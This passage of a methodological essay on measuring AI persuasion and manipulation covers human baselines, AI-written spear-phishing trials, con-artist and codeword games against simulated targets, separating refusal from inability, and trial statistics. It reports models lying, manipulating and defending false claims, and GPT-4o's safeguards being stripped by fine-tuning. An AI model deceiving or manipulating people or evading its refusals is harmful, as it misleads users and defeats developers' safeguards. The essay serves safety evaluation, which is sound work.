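An evaluator should also give both sides the same rules on honesty. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false. A model that is free to invent facts therefore has an advantage over a human who sticks to the truth, and in the quiz Claude had explicit permission to lie.

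#### Repeated conversations and borrowed baselines

The size of the lead can depend on the length of the test. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude started about 13 points ahead of the humans, and its lead shrank by about one point with each further question. A one-question quiz would have made Claude look much more persuasive than the ten-question quiz did. Claude became less persuasive mainly when defending wrong answers, so people may have learned not to trust it.

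In a second study, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3 but recruited no new human persuaders. They compared it with those from the first study, using only the two question types that both studies included. When arguing for wrong answers, DeepSeek led the human persuaders by 6.5 points, compared with Claude's lead of 10.3 in the first study. But relative to people who took the quiz alone, DeepSeek lowered accuracy more than Claude did when arguing for wrong answers, by 17.5 points compared with 15.1. The question sets also differed, so neither comparison shows which model is better at deceiving people.

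### Why the average difference is close to zero

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. Each result was converted to Hedges' g, the difference between AI and humans divided by the standard deviation of people's answers, with a small correction for sample size. The average was 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.09.

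AI and humans may still differ in persuasiveness in particular settings. About 76% of the variation between the results was due to something other than chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true difference in a particular setting could range from about −0.2 to +0.3. The confidence interval is much narrower because it describes only the average difference.

The human baselines in these studies varied widely and included messages from a public health authority, propaganda, and the paid participants in the quiz. The studies also measured different outcomes, from changes of opinion to ratings of how effective a message seemed. The AI models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The search for studies ended in May 2025, before the experiments with debaters and canvassers, so the average is a poor guide to current models.

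Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation between studies using three factors: the model, the subject and whether there was a conversation. Together, these explained 82% of the variation, but the analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 results. It also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models. Limiting AI to a single message reduced its estimated persuasiveness by 0.05 when the researchers looked at that factor alone and by 0.49 when they included the others. They warn that the analysis may be overfitted, meaning that it may describe chance patterns in the results. It also leaves out the human persuaders' pay and preparation, so it can't show how much of the variation comes from using weak or strong human baselines.

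### The spear-phishing trial

Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person or small group. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) compared how well AI and human experts do it. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25.

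| Group | What recipients got | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The same adapted spam email for everyone | 12% |
| Human experts | The same email for everyone, written for students and researchers | 54% |
| AI | An individual email for each person, based on public information | 54% |
| AI with human help | As above, with human corrections where needed | 56% |

(The paper mentions 25 people in both the expert and the AI group, but no whole number of clicks out of 25 gives 54%, so the group sizes must have been slightly different.)

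The paper describes the AI emails as 350% better than the control. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure doesn't measure how well the AI writes. The control email was generic and the AI emails were personalized, so the 42-point gap combines the writer's skill with premise alignment. The human experts got the same 42-point gap with an email that was only loosely tailored to the group. Separating the two causes would have required a group that received generic emails written by the AI.

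The AI also had a different brief from the experts. It had facts about each recipient, while the experts wrote one email for everybody in their group. Equal click rates could mean that the AI wrote as well as the experts and the personal facts added nothing, or that it wrote less well and the facts made up for it. Each group also had only about 25 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference between AI and experts runs from roughly −28 to +28 percentage points. The trial was large enough to find a big difference from the control but far too small to show that AI and experts were equal.

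The journal version, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates. It calls the control "generic phishing", which makes the comparison easier to interpret.

#### Separating the writer from the personalisation

A much larger experiment included the missing group. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 people as part of a university's awareness training. Humans and language models each wrote both generic and personalised emails.

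The generic emails got clicks from 3.9% of recipients, compared with 10.0% for emails personalised by a language model and 24.2% for emails personalised by humans. The model's gain from personalisation was similar whether the researchers compared it with generic emails written by humans or by models.

The personalised AI emails were 2.6 times as effective as generic phishing but less than half as effective as spear-phishing emails written by people, so their apparent effectiveness would have depended on the baseline if the experiment had used only one. Including both shows that the models did about as well as humans at generic emails but much worse at personalised ones.

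This result doesn't contradict the tie in Heiding and colleagues' trial, because the two studies used different baselines. The experts in that trial wrote one email for a whole group, while the humans in the larger experiment wrote to individuals. The AI systems differed too. Czybik and colleagues ran open models on their own computers with little tuning, and describe their result as a conservative lower bound.

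Their table of earlier work lists nine studies, leaving out the trial with 101 people. Seven compared AI emails with generic emails written by people, and none of the nine compared AI emails with human spear phishing. One of them, by Weinz and colleagues, had 36,699 participants and found click rates above 30% in some cases, but it used generic emails, so it can't show how AI compares with a human who writes to individuals.

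### Percentage points and odds ratios

Once the evaluator has chosen a baseline, there are two common ways to express the difference from it. A percentage-point difference is one success rate minus the other. An odds ratio compares the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds ratio = [new rate / (1 − new rate)] / [baseline rate / (1 − baseline rate)]

The same odds ratio can correspond to very different changes in percentage points. Here is an odds ratio of 2 at a low and a high baseline:

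| Baseline rate | Baseline odds | Doubled odds | New rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204 | 0.0408 | 0.0408 / 1.0408 = 3.9% | +1.9 points |
| 60% | 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 | 3 | 3 / 4 = 75% | +15 points |

The same percentage-point increase can correspond to different odds ratios, depending on the baseline. An increase of 10 percentage points is an odds ratio of 6.7 if the baseline is 2%, but only 1.6 if the baseline is 60%.

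Percentage points are better for judging consequences, because they translate directly into numbers of people. If a million people talk to a model, an increase of 1.9 points means 19,000 more successes, and an increase of 15 points means 150,000. Readers can't tell from an odds ratio alone which of these to expect.

Odds ratios are usually better than percentage-point differences for comparing a model's performance across scenarios with different baselines. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people followed Claude's advice more often than humans' advice, by 3.5 percentage points when the persuaders defended correct answers and by 10.3 points when they defended wrong ones. Most of the gap between the two leads comes from a ceiling, because people already followed the humans' correct advice 85.1% of the time and Claude had little room to do better. The odds ratios are about 1.4 and 1.5, so the larger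 lead on wrong answers is weak evidence that Claude is especially good at deception.

Readers often mistake odds ratios for ratios of success rates. The mistake hardly matters at a baseline of 2%, where doubling the odds nearly doubles the rate, but at 60%, doubling the odds raises the rate by only a quarter, to 75%. Czybik and colleagues may have made this mistake when they reported that personalisation yields click rates 2.74 times as high as traditional methods. The click rates were 10.0% and 3.9%, which gives a ratio of 2.6, while the odds ratio is 2.74. The gap is wider in Heiding and colleagues' trial, where the AI emails got 4.5 times as many clicks as the control but the odds ratio is 8.6.

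Ratios between two effects need even more care because they become unstable when the smaller effect is near zero. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes AI as more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations. But the canvassers raised donations by only 6.6% of the available bonus compared with a neutral conversation, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.6. If the AI's lead of 14.7 points over the canvassers is right, the true ratio could be from about 2 to 11.

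A ratio can rise while the difference shrinks. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers asked people for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The difference between them shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5, but the ratio rose from 1.8 to nearly 5. Reporting only the ratio would be badly misleading, because both effects had almost disappeared.

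The unit of a reported lead also matters. The AI's 8.2-point lead over random laypeople is a distance on a 0–100 opinion scale, while Claude's 7.6-point lead in the quiz is a difference in how often people chose the answer it defended. An odds ratio makes sense for the quiz but not for the opinion scale, because responses on that scale aren't successes or failures. For yes-or-no outcomes, the evaluator should publish the number of people and the success rate in every group, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

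## Testing on simulated people and separating refusal from inability

Tests on people are slow and expensive, and can ethically involve only small stakes. Many evaluators therefore use a second language model as the target, which lets them run thousands of conversations, including ones about fraud, without harming anyone. They then use a fixed rule or a third model, called the judge, to determine whether the tested model succeeded.

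MakeMePay, the con-artist test, relies mainly on a rule to detect donations. The target plays someone who has just received $100 and wants to use it rationally. It donates by writing the amount in a set format, which a program can detect. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, published in February 2025, reports results from 1,000 conversations per model with GPT-4o as the target. GPT-4.5 received donations most often, in 57% of conversations, but OpenAI's research agent, deep research, collected the largest share of the available money, 21%. GPT-4.5 had often asked for only $2 or $3. Which model seems more dangerous therefore depends on whether an evaluator counts donations or dollars.

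MakeMeSay also needs a judge. The tested model gets a secret codeword, such as "crate", and has to make the target say it first. The target then learns about the game and tries to guess the word, and the judge rules on the guess. The tested model wins only if the target said the codeword and can't identify it. GPT-4.5 won 72% of these games and deep research won 24%, even though deep research extracted the most money in the other game.

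### How the simulated target sets the difficulty

An evaluator can change the difficulty of these tests by rewriting the target's instructions. *Make Me Pay*, a version of the test for the Inspect evaluation software, comes with three targets. The "balanced" target is cautious about money, the "guarded" target is told that the other side will try to deceive it and that it must never give money away, and the "generous" target wants to donate as soon as possible. A donation rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which target they used.

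If the target is easy to persuade, every competent model scores near the maximum, as happened with the Shanghai lab's simulated voter. Benign Request, one of the nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues reran, had the same problem because its target accepted almost every request until it was instructed to resist. That instruction was in the original study's code but not in the prompt printed in its paper, so anyone who rebuilt the test from the paper would have made it far easier. Very strict instructions cause a different problem. If the target is told never to pay, the tested model can succeed only by getting the target model to disobey its instructions, which may have little to do with persuading people.

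In three of the nine original tests, the tested model also played its own target. This mixes persuasiveness with resistance, as these invented success rates show:

| Persuader | Model A as target | Model B as target |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 70% |
| Model B | 20% | 45% |

Model A is more persuasive than Model B, whichever of them plays the target. But if each model plays the target it is trying to persuade, A scores 40% and B scores 45%, because A is also harder to persuade. Using the same target for every model keeps this difference out of the scores.

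### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as the target and GPT-4o as the judge wherever a test needed one. Their fifteen models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. They also measured each model's general capability by averaging its results on two standard benchmarks, one for knowledge and reasoning and one for following instructions.

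| Test | What the tested model does | What decides the score | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Argues for a social or political claim | Target's stated support | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Defends one of two debate arguments | Judge's comparison with a GPT-4 text | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Encourages the target to eat less meat | Target's stated intention | 0.63 |
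| Rewrite Text | Makes a human's text more persuasive | Scorer trained on people's judgements | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Gets the target to say a codeword | Rule and judge | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talks a resisting target into a harmless request | Judge's rating of the attempt | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Plays a con artist | Dollars donated | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Writes a paragraph supporting a false answer | Target's answer | −0.57 |
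| Mislead Debate | Defends a wrong answer in a three-way debate | The other two debaters' answers | Not calculated |

A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. The average over all pairs of tests was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.00 to 0.50 that reflects the choice of models. This average leaves out Mislead Debate because its results were too unstable, but including it hardly changes the figure. Seven models came first on at least one test, and one of them, Claude Fable 5.1, came first on two tests and last on another.

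Random variation explains little of this disagreement. Each of the other eight tests gave consistent results across two halves of its items, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation only to 0.29.

The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten smaller models but 0.00 among the five frontier models. Most tests ranked the weakest models near the bottom, but their rankings of the rest differed. Some of this is expected, because models of similar ability are harder to rank and five is a very small sample. But safety decisions are mostly about frontier models, and on average their ranking on one test did not predict their ranking on another.

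#### Changing the target or the judge

When the researchers reran two tests with a small Claude model as the target, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 for Subjective Opinion and 0.83 for Benign Request. Repeating part of each test with the original target had given correlations of 0.85 and 0.72, so changing the target altered the rankings about as much as running the test again. A new target can still change the success rates, as the fivefold range on the *A Thousand Faces* benchmark showed.

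A second judge produced almost the same rankings on Rationale and MakeMeSay (0.97 or higher) but a less similar ranking on Benign Request (0.73), where the judge rates how effective an attempt was. The researchers could compare the main judge with people only on Rationale, where it agreed with 77% of 211 human verdicts.

The instructions for the target can matter more than which model plays it. The models ranked differently against Reduce Meat's easy and hard simulated people (correlation −0.30), so a different model could have come first if the test had included more conversations with the hard one.

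#### Persuasion scores and general capability

Most of the tests ranked more capable models higher. Subjective Opinion's ranking was closer to the capability ranking than to any other persuasion test's, so a developer learns little from it beyond what standard benchmarks already show. Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlated at 0.56, but the correlation fell to −0.01 once the researchers controlled for capability, so the two tests agreed only because both followed capability. Across all pairs of tests, controlling for capability lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15.

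Dementaviciute and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on people by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which larger models lost most of their advantage after an adjustment for basic task completion, such as staying on topic. Knowing why a model scores well is useful, but an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous it is shouldn't adjust its score for capability, because a model that persuades people through general capability is still persuasive.

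The five tests of open persuasion agreed fairly well with one another (0.56 on average). The three reliable tests of manipulation (False Claim, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay) agreed neither with one another (0.03) nor with the other five (0.06). Like the grouping by what the target gives up, this split could be due to chance (p = 0.39 after the same correction), but it could also plausibly arise because some capable models refuse to manipulate.

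### Six environments for manipulation

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) found even less agreement between tasks. They tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six simulated environments. In Sales, the model answers a buyer's questions about a product, and its score is the share of its answers that are misleading or false. In Village Commons, the model scores higher the less it contributes to a shared pool of money. In Debate, it defends a false claim, and its score depends on whether three simulated jurors move towards its side.

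For each of the first five environments, the researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated when they had permission to. The rank correlations between pairs of environments averaged 0.055 and ranged from −0.60 to about 0.55. The researchers conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate.

Six models are too few to support that conclusion. Each correlation has a standard error of about 0.45, so the result for any one pair of environments is very weak evidence. The scores also measure different things, since Sales and Village Commons record what the model does, while Debate records whether its arguments succeed. The model that did best in Debate was the most honest seller, but it may have been a skilled debater that was disinclined to lie to customers. In another environment, Bargaining, each model negotiates against a copy of itself. The score counts the model's own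 exaggerations, so the copy's resistance matters less than in a persuasion test, but a model may still exaggerate more when its opponent also exaggerates.

The scenarios also varied in how freely the instructions allowed manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how much it needed manipulation to succeed. The need for manipulation mattered most in Debate, Sales and Committee (where the model favours one of several job candidates or similar options). In Debate, this need depended on the jurors' starting views, which had four times the effect of the next factor. A penalty for lying mattered most in Bargaining, and the instructions mattered most in Village Commons.

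From this pattern, the researchers inferred that misrepresenting facts depends mainly on how hard it is to succeed honestly, while misleading actions and promises depend mainly on instructions and rewards. They then predicted the result in a sixth environment, where the model sorts emails and has a hidden reason to suppress some of them, and the prediction held for all six models. However, the overall difference between the two kinds of environment was not statistically significant (p = 0.106) because six environments are too few. Until more environments are tested, it is safest to vary all three factors, since a test that varies only one may miss the factor that matters.

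### Refusals counted as failures

A model can fail because it isn't persuasive or because it won't try. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures:

score = share of scenarios attempted × success rate in those attempts

Five of the seven academic studies behind the nine tests did not mention refusals, so a reader can't tell whether a low score in those studies came from refusal or inability.

Dementaviciute and colleagues looked at this most closely in False Claim, where the tested model writes paragraphs in support of wrong answers to factual questions. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of defending it. When it argued as instructed, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

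Its overall score would therefore be about 0.36 × 91% = 33%. A model with the median success rate that declined only 12% of the time, the lowest share among the fifteen, would score 0.88 × 63% = 55%, well ahead despite being less persuasive. Across all the models, the share of declined paragraphs largely determined the ranking (correlation −0.81). When the researchers counted only paragraphs that supported the false answer, False Claim's average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

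Across the whole set of tests, the researchers could exclude only open refusals and empty replies. Doing so raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34, with most of the increase coming from two games. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of MakeMeSay, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every round of MakeMePay. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4.5 never refused to play MakeMeSay. A score of zero from one developer's model and 72% from another's could therefore reflect a difference in willingness alone.

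Counting refusals as failures shows what a user gets from the model as released. Excluding them gives a better estimate of what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals, for example with a jailbreak. Developers can measure this more directly by testing a version without the final safety training. According to Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models*, o1 got money from the target in about 25% of MakeMePay conversations before OpenAI added its safety measures and in about 11% afterwards. The lower figure doesn't mean o1 became worse at persuasion.

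#### The trouble with excluding refusals

If models refuse different scenarios, excluding refusals means scoring each model on a different set of scenarios, and some sets may be easier than others. Suppose two equally able models each succeed in 90% of easy scenarios and 30% of hard ones. The test has 50 easy and 50 hard scenarios. Model A refuses none, and model B refuses 40 of the hard ones. With refusals excluded, model A would score 60% and model B would score 80%.

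| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy scenarios: successes / attempts | 45 / 50 | 45 / 50 |
| Hard scenarios: successes / attempts | 15 / 50 | 3 / 10 |
| Score with refusals as failures | 60% | 48% |
| Score with refusals excluded | 60% | 80% |
| Score on the 60 scenarios both attempted | 80% | 80% |

Only the last row shows that the models are equally able.

Something similar may have happened in False Claim. GPT-5.6 Sol may have defended mostly the false answers that sounded plausible, which a target is also more likely to accept. Its 91% success rate could then overstate how persuasive it is. If it had defended every false answer, the rate could have been anywhere from 33% (if all the extra attempts had failed) to 97% (if they had all succeeded). Publishing this range with the 91% would show how much the exclusion leaves unknown.

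Comparing models only on scenarios that all of them attempted removes the unfairness but creates a selection problem. The most cautious model's refusals determine which scenarios remain, and those are likely to be the mildest. The set can also shrink to nothing. When Dementaviciute and colleagues excluded refused and empty attempts, none of the 250 MakeMePay rounds had a score for all fifteen models. Mislead Debate kept only 77 of its 185 usable questions, and its reliability fell from 0.74 to 0.39.

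Comparing two models at a time keeps more scenarios, because a third model's refusals no longer matter. However, each pair then has its own set of scenarios, and the results may not combine into one ranking. Another option is to match each harmful scenario with a harmless one that has the same kind of target and the same number of turns. Benign Request is a little like this, because Dementaviciute and colleagues kept only its ethically neutral scenarios so that refusals wouldn't dominate the score. The harmless scenarios show how well a model persuades when it has no reason to refuse, but it may be better or worse at persuading people of something harmful.

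Evaluators also need to look for indirect refusals. Searching for refusal phrases would have missed almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's corrections. Indirect refusals are easy to define in False Claim, because a paragraph either supports the wrong answer or doesn't. When a model plays a con artist badly, it is much harder to tell whether it is incompetent or holding back.

### Measuring willingness alone

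The Attempt to Persuade Eval, from *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), counts as an attempt any message that seems meant to change or reinforce what someone believes or intends to do, whether or not it works. Its 600 topics fall into six categories, from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and acts that almost everyone considers harmful. The tested model is told to persuade a simulated user who starts out disagreeing. One model judges whether each message is an attempt, and another detects refusals.

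All the models tried to persuade the user on the harmless topics. On the clearly harmful ones, GPT-4o tried in 59 of 100 cases, although it refused all 100 requests for direct help with the same acts. A test of direct requests would therefore have missed these attempts. Some models neither refused nor tried to persuade. Qwen3-32B often responded this way to harmful topics, which is why the test has a separate "no attempt" category.

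The judge agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of messages overall and on 77% of those about harmful topics. Five different judges, given the same GPT-4o conversations on harmful topics, labelled 56% to 65% of opening replies as attempts to persuade. Even a measure of willingness depends on the simulated target. GPT-4o refused 28% of the time when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 19% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

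Attempts can also be weak or strong. Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade at different intensities and had the judge estimate the intensity. The judge became much less accurate as the number of levels grew, so they kept the yes-or-no measure. A model that always makes weak attempts therefore scores the same as one that always makes strong attempts.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested three models from late 2025 in a February 2026 update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade the user on the clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 35% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75% when two sentences were removed from the prompt, one about a research study and one urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it.

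The amount of reasoning before each reply had a much larger effect. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade about 90% of the time with little reasoning, but only about 25% with a lot. At the higher setting, it would have seemed more cautious than its predecessor, whose reported rate was 35%. That contradicts the update's headline that Gemini got worse. The other two models stayed near zero at every setting. Evaluators should therefore state the model version, prompt and reasoning level when they report willingness.

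Willingness can also change after release. In the original study, the researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove GPT-4o's safeguards. Its refusal rates on five kinds of harmful topic fell from 9–39% to 0–2%. Low willingness therefore protects the public less if outsiders can retrain the model.

### How well simulated targets predict people

Simulated targets are poor at predicting which arguments change a particular person's mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other hadn't. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

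Since half the replies had persuaded the real posters, a realistic target should have accepted about half. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% and GLM-4.7 about a third. The same persuader would therefore look more than twice as successful against Gemini as against GLM. The models were also more likely to accept replies that stayed close to the original post, while people were more often persuaded by replies with new content. A persuader that repeats what the target has just written could therefore do better in a simulation than with people.

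These results may make the models look slightly worse than they are. Posters may not have read every reply, so some replies counted as failures might have worked if they had been read. The study also didn't include a test of other people on the same predictions, which they might have found difficult too.

A group's average reaction is easier to simulate than an individual's, if the simulation starts from real opinions. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had 391 British people rate their agreement with three statements before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six language models then simulated every participant. Given each person's actual starting opinion, five of the six showed no clear bias towards agreement or disagreement, although their typical error for an individual was 0.6 to 0.8 points on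 a five-point scale. When the models had to generate the starting opinion from the person's demographics and personality, all six failed.

Even with the right starting opinions, the simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by less. An evaluator who counts any movement towards the persuader's side as success would therefore overestimate how persuasive a model is, and one who counts only large changes would underestimate it. The average shift could still be about right.

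Simulated targets may also be persuaded by messages that contain no argument. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared five frontier models with a program that only repeated that the claim was true or false. The program ranked second of the six persuaders when the target was an ordinary language model, and first when the target's prompt also included a list of related beliefs. In one conversation, repetition alone moved the target's belief from 3% to 92%.

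The researchers also built a target that stores its beliefs as linked probabilities and updates them by a fixed rule after each message. This target is harder to sway with repetition, and the repeating program came last against it. A judge model rated its conversations about as human-like as those of real people (81 and 80 out of 100), compared with 65 for the ordinary simulated target. But all the targets had nearly the same average error when the researchers checked them against the beliefs of 76 real people, so there is little evidence yet that the new target predicts people better.

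This also limits how much the check with a second target can show. In Dementaviciute and colleagues' study, two ordinary language models ranked the persuaders similarly. But Chen and colleagues' eight models agreed with one another much more than with people, so two simulated targets may agree because they differ from people in the same ways.

Another way to control a target is to give it an explicit rule for changing its mind. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried several such rules in simulated criminal trials. One of them, from economics, can be written in odds:

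new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. When α and β both equal 1, the update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for rational updating. A β below 1 describes someone who reacts too little to evidence. Suppose the target thinks a claim is 20% likely (odds of 0.25) and hears evidence with a strength of 6. A rational target moves to odds of 1.5, or 60%. With β = 0.5, the target moves to odds of 0.61, or 38%. An evaluator can therefore make the target harder to persuade by a known amount, which makes the difficulty of a test easier to describe and repeat. Large models could follow such rules approximately from a prompt alone, while small ones needed training. The evaluator still has to find out which values of α and β fit real people.

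The tested model may also behave differently towards a simulated person. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative techniques in conversations with simulated participants than with real ones, and think this was probably because the simulated participants talked differently. A count of manipulative messages from a simulation could therefore overstate how many real users would receive.

An evaluator can check a simulated target by testing a few persuaders of very different strength on both people and the simulation, using a harmless topic. One persuader should only repeat the claim. If the simulation ranks that persuader highly, or puts the others in a different order from the human test, its rankings on harmful topics don't deserve much trust. Passing this check is some reason to use the simulation for topics too dangerous to test on people, although nobody can compare its rankings on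 those topics with human results.

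## Designing the trial and adjusting for difficulty

When models attempt different mixes of easy and hard scenarios, ranking them by total score can put them in the wrong order. In this invented example, model A attempted mostly easy scenarios and model B mostly hard ones.

| | Hard scenarios | Easy scenarios | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 of 100 (10%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 160 of 600 (26.7%) |
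| Model B | 60 of 500 (12%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 95 of 600 (15.8%) |

Model B has the higher success rate on both kinds of scenario, but its overall rate is much lower than A's because five-sixths of its attempts were hard. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Weighting both kinds equally gives 20% for A and 23.5% for B. B would also lead under any other weights, as long as both models get the same ones, with a lead ranging from 2 percentage points if all scenarios were hard to 5 if all were easy.

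A significance test on the totals would make the mistake worse, because A's lead of 10.8 points is more than four times its standard error and so looks solid. After weighting, B leads by 3.5 points, barely more than the standard error of 3.1. The evaluator should conclude that B may be slightly better, but that the scenarios were split too unevenly between the models to tell. If each model had attempted 300 scenarios of each kind, the same 1,200 attempts would have given a standard error of 2.3.

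### Giving every model the same scenarios

In a crossed design, every model faces the same scenarios, so none gets an easier set. This also makes comparisons more precise. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics package for AI evaluation, recommends comparing systems in pairs on the same items because the noise they share cancels out.

If the targets are people, the evaluator can randomly assign each person to one combination of model and scenario. With 6 models, 25 scenarios and 16 people per combination, that takes 2,400 people. Adding a control condition as a seventh model takes another 400 people and gives every scenario its own baseline. All the combinations should run over the same weeks, so that a news story about chatbots or fraud affects every model alike. People who quit halfway should stay in the analysis. If one model annoys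 people into leaving, those who remain are probably more agreeable, and dropping the others would make that model look more persuasive than it is.

Each person could instead face several scenarios, which lowers recruitment costs but lets one attempt influence the next. In Hydari and colleagues' phishing data, one click influenced the next more strongly when the two emails used similar persuasion cues. The evaluator should therefore randomise the order and keep similar scenarios apart.

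Older results rarely come from a fully crossed design, but an evaluator can often still compare them. If models A and B share no scenarios but each shares some with model C, the evaluator can compare A and B through C, though less precisely than in a direct comparison. Without a chain of shared scenarios connecting two models, the evaluator can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or hard scenarios. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that statistical software may still produce an estimate in this case, but it comes from the assumptions built into the analysis, not from the data.

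### A regression for skill, difficulty and people

The usual way to analyse such a trial is a mixed-effects logistic regression. It adds up several influences on the log odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

log odds of success = average + AI model + scenario + person + (AI model × scenario)

Log odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and negative values mean less than that. Here is an invented conversation:

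| Term | What it describes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average | A typical model, scenario and person (25% chance) | −1.1 |
| AI model | This model is better than most | +0.4 |
| Scenario | This scenario is harder than most | −1.0 |
| Person | This person is easier to persuade than most | +0.3 |
| AI model × scenario | This model does worse in this scenario than its general skill would suggest | −0.2 |
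| **Total** | **17% chance of success** | **−1.6** |

A mixed-effects regression treats some terms as fixed and others as random. The AI models are fixed because the evaluator wants to know about those particular models. The people are random because they represent a larger population, and the regression mainly estimates how much people vary. The person term requires at least two scenarios per person. With only one, the regression can't separate a person's susceptibility from chance, so the evaluator should instead use characteristics measured beforehand, such as starting belief.

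The last term, the interaction, is the easiest to forget. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) showed with simulations that the rate of false positives can become "catastrophically high" when a statistical model allows people or materials to differ in their overall level but not in how they respond to the treatment.

Suppose two models are equally skilled overall, both succeed about 30% of the time, and each model's rate in a given scenario typically differs by 5 percentage points from what its skill and the scenario's difficulty would predict. The evaluator uses four scenarios and leaves the interaction between model and scenario out of the analysis. A test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one 19% of the time with 400 conversations per model, 58% with 4,000 and 86% with 40,000. With more conversations, the evaluator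 measures more precisely which model happens to suit those four scenarios, and mistakes this for a difference in general skill.

### Scenarios as a sample

The scenario term and the interaction should be random too. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for testing a few words on many people and drawing conclusions about words in general. According to Barr and colleagues, Clark argued that words and sentences have peculiarities just as people do, and that the analysis has to allow for both. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson later found by simulation that allowing for only one of the two can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

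The same mistake persisted elsewhere in psychology. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) calls it a "pervasive but largely ignored problem" and demonstrates it on well-known data sets. Persuasion researchers had raised it earlier. A 1983 article by Jackson and Jacobs called for using several messages per treatment instead of one, and for treating differences between messages as random variation in the analysis, according to *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"* (Brashers and Jackson, 1999).

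Some researchers preferred to run studies with one message each and combine them later in a meta-analysis. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* compares this approach with testing several messages in one study, and finds the multiple-message design more dependable, efficient and practical. The case for that design is stronger for AI models, because a model may be obsolete before researchers have run enough single-scenario studies of it to combine.

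Evaluators write their scenarios or pick them from a library rather than drawing them at random, so there is no well-defined population for the sample to represent. The results therefore extend only to scenarios of the kind that similar evaluators would write, which may differ from what a real manipulator would try. Treating the scenarios as fixed limits the conclusion even further because, as Wolsiefer explains, results from a fixed set of stimuli apply to other people "only if the exact same stimuli are used". That is acceptable when an evaluator cares about exactly those scenarios, for example because a regulator has listed them, but few readers of a persuasion test interpret its results so narrowly.

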